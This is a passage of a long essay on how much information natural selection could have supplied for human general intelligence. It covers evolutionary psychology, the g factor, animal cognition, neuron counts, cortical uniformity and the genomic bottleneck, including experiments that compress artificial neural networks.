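The bit budgets limit how much selection could have added to the human mind, but they don't explain why selection would have favoured a general ability to solve problems. Evolutionary psychologists, who study the mind as a product of natural selection, have found this surprisingly hard to explain.

Selection builds a trait by favouring it repeatedly. A bird that remembers where it hid its seeds does slightly better each winter, and so do its descendants, because they hide seeds too. After thousands of winters the species has an excellent memory for hiding places, which may not help it with anything else.

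Suppose lightning sets fire to the brush beside a camp, and someone stops the flames by digging a trench. The next emergency is a flood, then a drought. A gene that helped only with digging trenches would rarely be useful, so it couldn't spread. Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, two founders of evolutionary psychology, described the general difficulty in 2002. Koenigshofer (2017), in *General Intelligence*, presents it as a paradox, because selection can respond only to conditions that recur across generations, yet human intelligence can "exploit the novel features of unique situations".

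The disadvantages of a general ability also seem to outweigh its benefits. A digging wasp that is interrupted while measuring a hole for its larva has to start the whole sequence again. This is inflexible, but the wasp never has to work out what to do. An animal that reasons must pick out the relevant facts and choose among countless possible actions, perhaps while a predator is approaching. *The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017), a review published with commentaries by other researchers, adds that general abilities seem to need a lot of brain tissue, which uses a lot of energy.

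### Special mechanisms and new problems

Cosmides and Tooby think the mind consists largely of dedicated intelligences, each of which evolved to solve a recurring problem, such as learning a language or noticing when someone takes a benefit without giving anything in return. They call the ability to solve new problems improvisational intelligence, and suggest that it comes from combining the dedicated intelligences. These contain a great deal of knowledge about the world, but normally a real event has to trigger them. If people could trigger them by imagining an event, they could use that knowledge to plan. For example, someone could picture a log across a river and judge whether it would bear their weight before anyone moved it.

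Kanazawa objected in *General Intelligence as a Domain-Specific Adaptation* (2004) that Cosmides and Tooby never explain how the mechanisms came to work together, or how imagination came to trigger them. This is a serious gap, since the ability is general only because the mechanisms combine. The psychologist X. T. Wang suggests a partial answer in a commentary on Burkart and colleagues. Many dedicated mechanisms need the same operation, such as handling numbers. That need recurs in every generation, so selection could build one shared mechanism to perform the operation.

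Kanazawa proposes that general intelligence began as another dedicated mechanism, one for solving new problems. If fires, floods and droughts came often enough, a different one each time, a mutation that helped people reason would spread. On this view, general intelligence was a minor ability for most of our history, and it seems general now because people live among things like schools, cars and money, nearly all of which are new in evolutionary terms.

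This theory predicts that people with high intelligence scores will do better on new kinds of problem but not on ancient ones. Kanazawa tests it with a puzzle called the Wason selection task. Each of four cards has a letter on one side and a number on the other, and the rule might be that any card with an A has a 3 on the back. To check the rule, people must turn over the card showing an A and the card showing a 7, because an A behind the 7 would break it. Only 10 to 20 per cent choose both. Most people get the puzzle right when the same logic is applied to a social rule, such as a minimum age for drinking alcohol.

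In an experiment that Kanazawa cites, students who solved the abstract version averaged 1,270 on the SAT, an American college entrance test, 83 points more than those who failed. When the problem involved social rules, the gap was 36 points in one test and 9 in another. Kanazawa also found that Americans with larger vocabularies had more schooling and higher incomes, but were no more likely to have married and had slightly fewer children. The family results are weak evidence, because people who score well may want fewer children.

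A larger experiment on reasoning contradicts the prediction. The psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman and three colleagues gave people 70 problems of this type, some with arbitrary rules, some about physical danger and some about social exchange. Kaufman describes the experiment in Scientific American's *Is General Intelligence Compatible with Evolutionary Psychology?* People found the danger and exchange problems easier, as Cosmides and Tooby would expect. But those who scored higher on general intelligence were more accurate on all three kinds, so general intelligence also helps with ancient problems.

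Koenigshofer's more basic objection is that a problem can't be both non-recurrent and frequent. This is partly a dispute about words, since a class of problems can recur even if no single problem does. For example, the immune system can make antibodies against molecules that none of our ancestors encountered, because all these molecules have shapes that an antibody might bind to. But new problems in Kanazawa's sense need not have anything in common except being new, and it is hard to see how selection could build a mechanism for novelty alone.

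### What new problems have in common

The psychologists Chiappe and MacDonald argued in 2005 that general intelligence is an adaptation to a changing and unpredictable environment. If an animal's food supply changes every few years, it can't rely on inherited solutions, but an ability to learn will help it each time. They wanted to drop the requirement that features of the environment recur and instead count a trait as an adaptation if it produces useful results often enough. Koenigshofer replies that "often enough" still requires recurrence.

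That is true, but it hardly weakens the theory, because learning can be useful in every generation even if each generation has to learn different things. Samuel Nordli and Peter Todd give an example in another commentary on Burkart and colleagues. The landmarks around an animal's den differ from one generation to the next, so selection can't build a map of them into the brain. But they stay the same for much of the animal's life, and selection can build a mechanism that learns whatever stays the same for that long.

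Some evidence suggests that flexible behaviour helps animals when conditions change. Bird species with larger brains invent new behaviours more often and are more likely to survive when they arrive in a new region. But changing conditions favour many kinds of flexibility. The philosophers Andrew Buskell and Marta Halina point out that even bryozoans, which are simple colonial animals, adjust to their surroundings. So an unpredictable environment explains why animals adjust and learn, but not why any of them reason.

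Koenigshofer argues that new problems have features in common. Fires and floods differ in their details, but in both, causes produce effects, similar things behave in similar ways, and some events tend to occur together. These relations have held in every generation, so selection could build mechanisms for detecting them. Koenigshofer thinks general intelligence is a collection of such mechanisms, including those for categorizing things, inferring causes and drawing analogies. For example, someone who has seen wood float can work out in their first flood that a log might carry them.

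This seems to solve the logical puzzle. Kaufman similarly argues that any regularity can drive selection if it affects survival and genes affect how well an animal copes with it. But cause and effect matter to koalas as much as to chimpanzees, so the theory doesn't explain why some species reason so much better than others. The theory also makes the old argument over whether mechanisms are special or general partly a matter of labels, because a mechanism that specialises in relations found in every problem is general for most purposes.

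### A by-product of something else

The use of general intelligence for calculus is certainly a by-product. The disputed question is whether the underlying ability to reason is one too.

Nordli and Todd suggest how a general ability might have begun as a specialized one. All vertebrates have basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that help an animal try out movements, keep the ones that bring rewards and turn them into habits. Nordli and Todd think a process that first searched for useful movements may later have been used to search for useful ideas. Language might be another source of general ability. The cognitive scientist Franck Ramus notes that language may have evolved purely for communication, although people now use it in many kinds of thinking.

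The main difficulty for these accounts is that brain tissue needs energy throughout life, especially during growth, and a larger brain takes longer to mature, whereas a by-product such as the redness of blood requires nothing extra. Selection would tend to shrink the brain if the extra tissue brought no benefit. But reasoning could still be a by-product if the benefit came from better memory or social skill.

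The two views can both be right about different stages of a trait's evolution. Selection often improves a trait that first appeared as a side effect. In that case, selection has to supply new information only for the improvements.

### What the g factor can show

Researchers often look for general intelligence in the g factor, which summarises the correlations between people's test scores. It gives each person a single score and typically accounts for about 40 per cent of the differences in test performance. It predicts school results, job performance and health better than any specific ability does.

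The 40 per cent needs some interpretation. Suppose there are k tests, and every pair has the same correlation r. In principal component analysis, a common way of extracting the factor, its share of the variation is

share = [1 + (k − 1)r] / k

With five unrelated tests, r is zero and the share is already 20 per cent. A correlation of only 0.25 between tests raises it to 40 per cent.

Even strong correlations wouldn't show what caused them. If we tested the brakes, lights and engines of a thousand cars, the cars that had stood in the rain for years would do badly on everything. The results would yield a g factor for cars, although no part of a car has the function of general performance.

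Ramus argues that a gene usually affects several properties of the brain, each property affects several abilities, and each ability affects several tests. Test scores would therefore be correlated even if the mind consisted entirely of special-purpose mechanisms. Rosalind Arden and Brendan Zietsch add that mutations are mostly harmful, so one that affects several abilities will usually make them all worse.

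Ramus concludes that the g factor needs no evolutionary explanation of its own. That seems right, but it doesn't imply that reasoning is a by-product. Even if selection built every part of the ability to reason, the correlations between people's scores on different tests could be a side effect of genes that affect several abilities.

### Mice, monkeys and apes

Burkart and colleagues reviewed studies that looked for general intelligence in other animals. If mice or monkeys have a version of it, selection had far longer to build it than the few million years since our split from chimpanzees.

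The best evidence within a species comes from laboratory mice. Researchers typically test whether the mice can learn routes through mazes, tell smells apart and avoid something unpleasant. A g factor usually explains 30 to 40 per cent of the differences between mice in these tests, much as in humans. A study of 43 mice compared their g scores with 21 other measures, including balance, strength and reactions to stress. Neither fear nor physical ability explained the g scores, though mice that explored more tended to score higher.

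Mice with high scores also did better on two tests of reasoning. In one, they had to work out the meaning of an unfamiliar item by ruling out the items they knew. In the other, they had to find an efficient way to search a complex maze. Training the mice's working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it, raised their general scores, mostly by improving their attention.

There are fewer studies of individual differences in primates, and their results are less consistent. Among 30 rhesus monkeys, a single factor explained 48 per cent of the variation on six tasks. But the monkeys ranged from young adults to animals of nearly 30, and the factor declined with age, so ageing could have produced much of the correlation. A study of 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-old children found no general factor in either species. A later study found one in 99 chimpanzees given a similar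 set of tasks, and got similar results when 86 of them were retested two years later. Since the earlier study failed to find a general factor even in humans, its negative result for chimpanzees is weak evidence.

Other researchers have compared whole species. One analysis combined nine kinds of laboratory experiment on 24 groups of primates, and a single general factor correctly predicted 85 per cent of the rankings between them. Another used published reports of 62 primate species inventing behaviours, learning from each other, using tools, extracting hidden food and deceiving one another, and one factor explained 65 per cent of the variation. Species with larger brains scored higher on both factors. But when researchers analysed the individual results of 99 animals from seven primate species on 17 tasks, they found no general factor.

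Burkart and colleagues conclude that the evidence fits general abilities better than a mind made only of special-purpose mechanisms, but several commentators doubt this. David Shuker and colleagues point out that observers will see more invention, tool use and deception in a large group of monkeys than in a small one, because there are more monkeys to watch. This could create a correlation between the behaviours without any difference in intelligence. Ludwig Huber adds that tool use is a poor guide to general ability, since New Caledonian crows are famous for it but have no proven advantage over carrion crows in other kinds of thinking.

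Jayden van Horik and Stephen Lea question what the tasks measure. An animal that quickly learns to associate a colour with food will probably also be quick to associate a place with food, and will score well on both tasks without reasoning. They recommend training all the animals to the same standard and then giving them a single trial with something new. The reasoning tests in mice partly address this criticism, but researchers have seldom run similar checks on primates.

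Evidence that an animal can carry an idea from one area to another doesn't depend on a g factor. Irene Pepperberg, who taught grey parrots to use English words, describes training a parrot to answer "none" when two objects had nothing in common or did not differ. Without further training, the parrot later used the word for two objects of equal size, and then for a quantity absent from a collection. Pepperberg also cites a finding that parrots and crows have at least as many forebrain neurons as some primates with much larger brains.

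### Telling an adaptation from a by-product

By Williams's test, an adaptation should show signs of design. One such sign would be a part that is useless without general reasoning. A candidate is people's ability to notice when they should stop and think, which Gordon Pennycook and David Rand highlight. Suppose a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, and about 65 per cent of students at one Canadian university gave that answer. The right answer is 5 cents. Doubting a first thought helps only if slower thinking can then take over, so the two abilities seem to belong together. But schools also teach children to check their answers. The case for design would be stronger if this habit developed reliably in people who had never been to school.

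The drawbacks of large brains are better evidence that selection favored general ability when they accompany reasoning in particular. Hyenas handle social problems about as well as the larger monkeys and apes do, yet researchers have no evidence that they are unusually clever at anything else. General ability therefore doesn't seem to follow automatically from social skill, which makes it harder to explain the apes' larger brains by social skill alone. Burkart and colleagues suggest that large brains are most useful in species that learn a lot from one another. Octopuses are a problem for this theory because they live alone and die young, yet have large brains for invertebrates and solve a variety of problems.

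A history of selection for general intelligence is the hardest thing to establish. Across primates, the abilities most closely tied to the general factor have evolved fastest, which Burkart and colleagues take as a sign that selection favoured it. They also cite a finding that these abilities are the most heritable in chimpanzees as evidence of recent selection. Arden and Zietsch reply that high heritability is, if anything, evidence against recent selection, because strong selection tends to remove the genetic differences that heritability depends on.

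Evidence that animals with better general ability leave more offspring in the wild would be more direct. Two studies came close to testing this by comparing general ability with mating success in male bowerbirds, which build elaborate structures to attract females. In one study of 21 males, those with higher general scores mated more often, but the other study, of 11 males, found no connection.

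## Is human general intelligence one mechanism scaled up or many working together?

In an online question session that LessWrong readers held with the anthropologist Henry Harpending and the physicist Gregory Cochran, who had written a book about recent human evolution, one reader proposed a test. If intelligence is simple, a single mutation might raise it a lot, for example by making the body grow more brain cells. If it takes many bits to specify, single mutations should hardly help. In the extreme case, where the genome specifies the brain's design like a long arbitrary string of digits, one mutation could correct only one digit.

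Harpending answered that IQ seems to "behave like a textbook quantitative trait". Quantitative traits, such as height, vary by degree and usually respond quickly to selective breeding, so he thought intelligence must be simple in some way. By contrast, he thought children's ability to learn a language is probably very complex, because it varies little from one person to the next.

Finding a single mutation that greatly raises intelligence wouldn't show that intelligence is simple. Whippets with two broken copies of the gene for myostatin, a protein that limits muscle growth, are far more muscular than other whippets, but the mutation only produces more of an already intricate tissue. A single mutation could enlarge a very complicated brain in the same way. Failing to find such mutations in living people wouldn't show that intelligence is complex either, because a variant that raised it a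 lot with few drawbacks would probably have spread to everyone long ago. The one-letter change that made the human gene ARHGAP11B work may be one such variant.

### Counting neurons

If the human brain is an ordinary primate brain with more of everything, it should have as many neurons as another primate would have at the same brain size. The neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel helped develop a way to count them. Researchers break up brain tissue in detergent until the cell nuclei float free, stir the liquid, and count the nuclei in a few small samples. A marker that sticks to a protein in neurons shows which nuclei came from neurons.

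Herculano-Houzel (2009), in *The Human Brain in Numbers*, describes how brain mass M grows with the number of neurons N:

rodents: M ∝ N^1.55

primates: M ∝ N^1.06

A rodent brain with ten times as many neurons would be about 35 times as heavy, because rodent neurons get larger as they become more numerous. A primate brain with the same increase would be only about 11 times as heavy. Extending these rules to a brain of 1.5 kilograms gives the following predictions, in billions of neurons.

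| | Rodent rule | Primate rule | Human brain (measured) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole brain | 12 | 93 | 86 |
| Cerebral cortex | 2 | 25 | 16 |
| Cerebellum | 10 | 61 | 69 |

The human brain has slightly fewer neurons in total than predicted for a primate, and its cortex has about a third fewer. By these counts, the human brain is simply a large primate brain.

The figure of 86 billion neurons comes from four men's brains. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, calculates from this sample that the true average could be anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. Five elderly women's brains, counted by the same method, averaged 67 billion, and nobody knows why the results differ so much. The women's brains were lighter, at about 1,290 grams, but the primate rule still predicts about 80 billion neurons at that weight. Neither sample suggests that humans have more neurons than the rule predicts.

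Animals with larger brains than ours are a harder test of the idea that intelligence depends on the number of neurons. An African elephant has 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a human. But Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found that 251 billion are in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. That leaves about 6 billion for the rest of the brain, including the cortex.

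Whales seemed to be a clearer exception, but the high neuron counts reported for them are now doubtful. *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex* estimated from sampled tissue that pilot whales have 37 billion neurons in the cortex, almost twice as many as humans. A similar method had given 12.8 billion for the smaller-brained minke whale. In *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025) cut half a minke whale's cortex into 148 blocks, counted the nuclei in every block, doubled the result and got 3.2 billion neurons. They studied only one animal, and not a pilot whale, but individual differences could hardly explain a fourfold gap.

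Enlarging a brain takes little information. Neurons descend from progenitor cells, which first multiply by dividing in two. One extra round of division doubles the number of neurons, so a threefold increase takes fewer than two extra rounds. *A Connectomic Hypothesis for the Hominization of the Brain* cites organoid studies in which one stage of the division cycle lasted 17.5 hours in human progenitors and 12.8 hours in chimpanzee progenitors. It suggests that small changes in gene regulation may have contributed to the brain's growth.

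It is much less certain that having more neurons explains why humans can do calculus. By the primate rule, humans have about three times as many neurons as gorillas, and gorillas have about three times as many as baboons. Yet gorillas don't seem to be as far ahead of baboons in cognitive ability as we are of gorillas. Herculano-Houzel suggests that cognitive ability may rise exponentially with the number of neurons, or jump once a brain passes some threshold. Either could be true, but counting neurons doesn't test either idea. *The ten-million-year explosion* (Peñaherrera-Aguirre, Sarraf and colleagues, 2023) estimated the general ability of 68 extinct primates and found that the biggest increase came after our ancestors split from the gorilla line. But it inferred these abilities from the volume of fossil skulls, so the result can't show whether brain size caused the increase.

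Researchers also dispute whether every part of the brain grew in proportion. *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers* cites early measurements by the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann, in which the prefrontal cortex, a region important for planning, made up nearly 30 per cent of the neocortex in humans and 17 per cent in chimpanzees. A later study, described in Neuroscience News' *Total Number of Neurons, Not Enlarged Prefrontal Region* (2016), counted cells and found no relative increase in prefrontal neurons. The two studies measured different things and may have drawn the region's borders differently. Even if Brodmann was right, changing the brain's proportions need not take much more information than changing its size.

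### One sheet of cortex

Extra neurons would be more useful if they could take on almost any task. In 1978 the American neuroscientist Vernon Mountcastle proposed that the whole neocortex performs the same basic operation, and that visual areas differ from auditory ones mainly in what they connect to. If so, evolution could have produced one small circuit and repeated it.

The anatomy partly supports Mountcastle. The neocortex is a thin sheet, usually with six layers. According to *The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry*, it begins in the embryo with common features throughout, and then gradients of chemical signals, and later neural activity, divide it into areas. Jorstad (2023) compared cells from eight areas of the human cortex. Excitatory neurons make other neurons more likely to fire, and inhibitory neurons make them less likely to. The balance between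 the two was similar everywhere except in the primary visual cortex, which also had some types of excitatory neuron that the other areas lacked. In *Comparative transcriptomics reveals human-specific cortical features*, Jorstad, Song and colleagues (2023) found that only a few hundred genes had a pattern of activity specific to humans.

The best-known experiments on this question used ferrets, which are born with very immature brains. Researchers cut off the normal input to the newborns' auditory thalamus, which relays sound signals to the cortex. Nerve fibres from the eyes grew into the thalamus instead, so the auditory cortex received signals from the eyes as it developed.

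Sharma, Angelucci and Sur (2000), in *Induction of visual orientation modules in auditory cortex*, then showed striped patterns to the animals. In a normal visual cortex, each neuron responds most to stripes at a particular angle, and neurons that respond to the same angle lie together in patches. The auditory cortex of four rewired ferrets had the same arrangement, and its neurons were as selective as those in a normal visual cortex. The map was less orderly, though. Patches for different angles meet at points, like the blades of a pinwheel, and the rewired cortex had only 1.1 of these points per square millimetre, compared with about 4.5 in a normal visual cortex.

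Other ferrets from the same line of research learned to respond one way to lights and another way to sounds. They could detect lights through the rewired pathway and lost most of this ability when the researchers destroyed the rewired auditory cortex.

Makin and Krakauer (2023), in *Against cortical reorganisation*, think neuroscientists have read too much into such results. They argue that detecting a light takes only a general ability to detect signals, which the auditory cortex may have had from the start. They also discuss mice that lost the patch of cortex serving one whisker. Forced use of that whisker could make nearby neurons that already responded to it more responsive, but it didn't make other neurons start responding. Makin and Krakauer conclude that an inborn blueprint limits what each area can do throughout life.

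Their objection leaves out that the rewired ferrets could also tell coarse stripes from fine ones, although less sharply than with normal vision. The objection is also less of a problem for Mountcastle than for the idea that cortex can turn into anything. If the auditory cortex could handle signals from the eyes because all sensory areas perform similar operations, then Mountcastle was at least partly right. The ferret experiments tested only sensory areas, so they don't show whether the areas we use for planning and reasoning work the same way.

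### What else a learning system needs

Even a perfectly uniform cortex would be only one component of the brain. Axios' *New brain map reveals thousands of cell types* (2023) reports that an atlas of the human brain found more than 3,300 types of cell, and many more types of neuron in the brain stem and hypothalamus than in the cortex. These regions help to control breathing, hunger, sleep and fear. Most of this variety is probably old, since *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* sorted the cells of a mouse brain into 5,322 types. (The two totals aren't directly comparable, because researchers can divide cells more or less finely.)

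Some of this machinery tells the rest of the brain what to learn. A simple rule for learning from reward is

new expectation = old expectation + a × (reward − old expectation)

where a sets the speed of learning. Suppose a rat expects nothing from a lever and gets a sugar pellet worth 1. If a is 0.1, its expectation rises to 0.1, then to 0.19 after the next pellet, and so on towards 1. Some of the brain's dopamine neurons fire roughly in line with the difference in brackets. The rule would take very few bits to write down, but it doesn't determine what counts as a reward.

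In 2013 the psychologists Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge taught rats that a lever's appearance meant a squirt of disgustingly salty water, and the rats learned to avoid it. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats crave salt, which they had never done before. The next time the lever appeared, the rats rushed over and nibbled it, before tasting any salt in their new state. The rule above can't explain this, since every squirt had been unpleasant. Something inborn must link the body's need for salt to the value of salty things. The genome has to supply similar links for food, warmth, pain and other basic needs, and each link needs its own sensors and settings.

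Infants also seem to start with some expectations about the world, which developmental psychologists call core knowledge. Within about an hour of birth, babies follow a face-like pattern with their eyes further than a scrambled one. In a 1992 experiment by the psychologist Karen Wynn, five-month-olds saw a doll disappear behind a screen and a hand add a second doll. When the screen dropped, they looked longer at one doll than at two, as if they had expected two. Five-month-olds have had plenty of time to learn about objects, so newly hatched chicks are better evidence of innate expectations. Chicks that hatch in the dark prefer face-like patterns the first time they see anything.

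Some well-known findings about infants have failed to replicate. In an earlier experiment, babies seemed to prefer a helpful puppet to an unhelpful one, but when dozens of laboratories repeated it in a study published in 2024, about half the babies chose each puppet.

Brain injuries can also remove one ability and leave others. In 2005, the neuropsychologist Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men with severe language loss who could no longer tell from a sentence whether a man had killed a lion or a lion had killed a man. They could still do arithmetic, including problems with brackets. So some adult reasoning doesn't rely on the brain's language system.

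Injuries can't show that selection built these systems separately. A stroke sometimes leaves people able to write but unable to read even their own writing. Writing is only about 5,000 years old, so learning must have created the specialised area that the stroke destroyed. Face recognition may depend on learning too. In 2017 Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues raised three monkeys without letting them see a face, and the monkeys did not develop the patches of cortex that normally respond to faces.

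Comparing children with chimpanzees is more informative about what the human line added. The study of 106 chimpanzees and 105 two-year-olds that found no general factor also compared the two species' average scores. The species did about equally well on problems about space, quantity and cause, but the children got about twice as many social problems right, such as learning a solution by watching someone else. If humans just had a larger version of the same general ability, the children should have been ahead on both kinds of problem. The comparison is imperfect, though, because two-year-olds have immature brains and the testers were human.

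Tooby (2015) argues in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* that whatever makes a program clever about one thing makes it stupid about others, which is the most extreme version of the case for many parts. If he is right, general ability can only come from combining dedicated programs, as in Cosmides and Tooby's improvisational intelligence. His claim is hard to defend as a universal law now that a single training procedure can give an AI model skill in many unrelated subjects, but it could still describe how evolution built the human mind. The clearest evidence that at least some parts of the mind are special-purpose is the inborn links between needs and rewards.

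### What the genetics of test scores can show

Harpending inferred from the way test scores vary that intelligence is simple. In a 2022 study of three million people, the geneticist Aysu Okbay and colleagues found nearly 4,000 genetic variants associated with years of schooling, a rough stand-in for cognitive ability. Most of the variants each make a difference of no more than a few weeks of schooling.

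Many genetic variants of small effect influence intelligence, but this doesn't show that intelligence has thousands of parts. Many such variants also influence short-sightedness, for example by making the eyeball slightly longer. A full list of them would help to predict who needs glasses, but we couldn't use it to work out how many bits selection needed to build an eye, because nearly everyone studied would have the same lens, retina and optic nerve.

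Heritability is no better a guide. It measures how much of the difference between people comes from differences in their genes. Genes specify the hand, but the number of fingers has a heritability close to zero, because most people with fewer than ten lost some in accidents.

Tooby and Cosmides argued in 1990 that complex adaptations must be nearly the same in everyone. Suppose a mental mechanism works only with particular variants of ten genes, and half the population has each variant. For simplicity, give everyone one copy of each gene. Only one person in 1,024 then has all ten variants. If that person has a child with a random partner, the child gets any one of the variants with probability ¾, and gets all ten with probability

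(¾)¹⁰ ≈ 0.06

Recombination breaks up the combination in about 94 per cent of the children, so selection has little chance to spread it. But if 99 per cent of people have each variant, about nine in ten have the full set. A mechanism with many essential parts therefore has to evolve gradually, and each new part has to be useful alongside parts that nearly everyone already has.

There are exceptions. Men and women differ in complex ways, but both sexes carry most of the genes for both designs, and a genetic switch early in development determines which one develops. The ruff, a wading bird, has three kinds of male with different plumage and courtship behavior. A block of about 125 genes maintains the difference. The block is inverted on some copies of the chromosome, so recombination can't easily break it up. Geneticists have found no comparable block for human reasoning.

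The argument applies best to mechanisms that fail when one part is missing. If many different combinations of genes work about equally well, recombination does little harm, and selection can act on all the variants at once, as in MacKay's model. People can then differ at thousands of positions in the genome and still share one design.

Harpending was comparing differences between people's test scores with language learning, an ability that nearly everyone has. If language learning counts as complex because it is nearly universal, general intelligence should too. But simple traits can also be universal, so universality doesn't settle whether either ability is complex.

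Geary (2020), in *Mitochondrial Functions, Cognition, and the Evolution of Intelligence*, defends the proposal that the g factor reflects how efficiently mitochondria, which supply cells with energy, support networks across the brain. The proposal, like Ramus's explanation of the g factor, is compatible with a mind made of many specialised parts.

### Crows and octopuses

Other animals can show whether a brain needs one particular design to be intelligent. The last common ancestor of birds and mammals lived roughly 320 million years ago and was probably not very clever, but some birds and mammals now have similar abilities. In 1998 the psychologists Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson let scrub jays, which belong to the crow family, hide worms and peanuts. The jays preferred worms but had learned that worms rot. They searched for worms when they returned after 4 hours and for peanuts after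 124 hours. They had remembered what they hid, where, and how long ago.

Where mammals have a six-layered neocortex, birds have a region made mostly of clusters of small, tightly packed neurons. According to Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, a macaw has about as many neurons in this region as a minke whale has in its cortex, although the macaw's whole brain weighs only about 20 grams. This fits the view that the number of neurons matters more than brain size or how the neurons are arranged.

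Three studies published in *Science* in February 2025 examined the origin of these similarities. One, from Fernando García-Moreno's laboratory in Spain, compared developing brains in chickens, mice and geckos. Birds and mammals both have circuits that process sensory information in similar steps, but the neurons in these circuits form in different places, at different times and with different genes active, so the circuits seem to have evolved separately. The other two studies, from groups in Heidelberg and Leuven, found that inhibitory neurons are much alike in birds and mammals, while excitatory neurons vary. Some excitatory neurons in birds resemble those in the deep layers of our cortex, and others have no close match.

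Birds and mammals, however, both inherited the basic organization of their brains from a common ancestor. *Mixed Signals and Interspecies Variation in the Plasticity of Adult Mammal Brains* notes that all vertebrate brains share a common structural plan and similar operating mechanisms. The basal ganglia, which help animals learn from reward, are part of this inheritance.

Octopuses are a better example of an independent origin. Their last common ancestor with us lived more than 500 million years ago and probably resembled a small worm. An octopus has about 500 million neurons, most of them in its arms, and its brain has no counterpart to the cortex. Octopuses can still learn to navigate mazes and open jars. But they inherited neurons, synapses and many signalling chemicals from that ancestor, so we can't use octopuses to estimate how hard those components are to evolve.

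If several designs work, selection needs fewer bits to find one of them, though the saving may be small. By Kimura's definition, having a thousand equally good designs instead of one reduces the requirement by log₂ 1,000, or about ten bits. Saving a kilobyte would take 2^8,000 equally good designs. There could be that many, because any large design has a huge number of variations that work equally well, but we can't tell from a few separate origins how many there are.

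Several lineages began with similar basic parts and became much cleverer. This suggests that the step from an ordinary animal brain to flexible problem-solving does not depend on one very improbable set of changes. The evidence extends only to the abilities of crows and octopuses, so it does not show whether the same is true of human abilities such as learning calculus.

### Which combinations fit the bit budgets

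An upper limit on how much information natural selection can supply only rules out theories of the mind that require more than that. The theory that one short learning rule explains the whole mind requires too little information to be ruled out this way. It fails instead because it leaves out rewards, inborn expectations and the brain's thousands of cell types.

A mixed theory fits the limits on selection better. Suppose the brain's many specialised parts are old, and recent human evolution mostly enlarged the system that learns from them. The old parts could take megabytes to specify without adding to the information selection had to supply in the last 6.5 million years. The enlargement might need only a few dozen selected changes, or a few hundred bits, which selection could supply in that time even at Kimura's rate of 0.29 bits per generation.

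Selection could also have built a few new mechanisms, perhaps for language or for learning from other people. If it supplied one bit per generation and a tenth of the total went to cognition, it could have added 26,000 bits to cognition since the split from chimpanzees, enough to determine about 2,600 changes at ten bits each. If a new mechanism took 500 changes, which is only a guess, that would be enough for five mechanisms.

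Fifty such mechanisms would take 250,000 bits, nearly all the information that selection could have added to the whole organism at that rate. They would fit easily into the 2 megabytes that the permissive estimate allows for cognition, but the genomes show little sign that selection added close to that much.

New mechanisms may also need far fewer than 500 changes if they reuse old ones. Young children watch other people closely and copy what they do, sometimes even the steps that serve no purpose. A few changes that made company and imitation more rewarding could direct an old learning system towards what other people know. The result might look like a new mechanism for culture, even though selection had supplied only a few dozen bits.

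## Where does an adult mind get the information its genome lacks?

*A critique of pure learning* (Zador, 2019) calculates how far the human genome falls short of listing every connection in the brain. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, so naming one takes log₂ 10¹¹, or about 37 bits. It also has roughly 10¹⁴ synapses, the junctions across which neurons signal to each other. Listing the target of each synapse would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome can hold at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, and selection probably controls only about a tenth of that, so the list is at least 600,000 times too long.

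A more conservative estimate in *Lost in translation* allows only one bit per synapse, which still comes to about 17,000 times the genome's capacity.

A genome can have room to specify every connection in a very small nervous system. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and a table of every possible connection between them would take about 90,000 bits, while its genome can hold 200 million bits.

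### Rules instead of lists

Larger animals need rules that apply to many neurons at once. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire up a grid of any size. Real rules often depend on cell type. Zheng and Meister (2024) report in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that the human retina has many millions of neurons but only about 100 types, and that a neuron's type determines which others it connects to. A table of how strongly each type connects to every other type would have about 10,000 entries. At five bits each, that is about 6 kilobytes, and the same table would work for a retina of any size.

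Zador calls the genome's small capacity a "genomic bottleneck", because everything an animal inherits about how to behave has to pass through it. Animals still inherit a lot of behavior. Colts walk within hours of birth, and spiders can hunt from the start. Closely related species of deer mice dig burrows of different shapes, and pups raised by a mother of another species still dig like their biological parents.

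Inherited wiring also prepares animals to learn. When young rats first explore outside the nest, cells in the brain's hippocampus begin to fire when the rat is in particular places, forming a map. Rats are born with the tendency to make these maps, but the contents of each map depend on where the rat has been.

Zador suggests that the genome's limited capacity may even be useful. Rules short enough to fit in a genome can't depend on many details, so they may work better in new situations than a precise list would.

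### Squeezing a network through a small genome

In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) tested this idea with artificial neural networks, programs made of simple units joined by connections of adjustable strength. One network recognised handwritten digits and had 636,010 adjustable numbers. The researchers gave each unit a label of ten binary digits. A much smaller network, which served as the genome, took the labels of any two units and calculated the strength of the connection between them.

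The researchers trained the large network on digits for a while, then trained the small one to approximate the large one's connections. The small network then built a new large network from scratch, and the cycle began again. After 500 cycles, the researchers tested a newly built large network before any further training. They did the same with a network that sorted photographs into ten categories.

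| Task | Compression | Correct when newly built | Correct after full training without compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
| Handwritten digits | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Photographs | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |

Guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time on either task. A newly built digit network did no better than guessing after the researchers shuffled its connections, so the small network had captured which units to connect, not just the typical strength of a connection. A network that played the video game BeamRider kept nearly all its skill at about 3,500-fold compression.

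The evidence that compression produces more general rules is mixed. In a simulation of a running cheetah, uncompressed networks often learned to make the cheetah tumble or slide on its back. Networks compressed about fivefold made it run normally, and they adapted faster when the researchers increased gravity by half. But compressed networks for recognising digits did not help with learning to recognise clothing. Compressed networks for photographs started with a higher score but then learned no faster than others.

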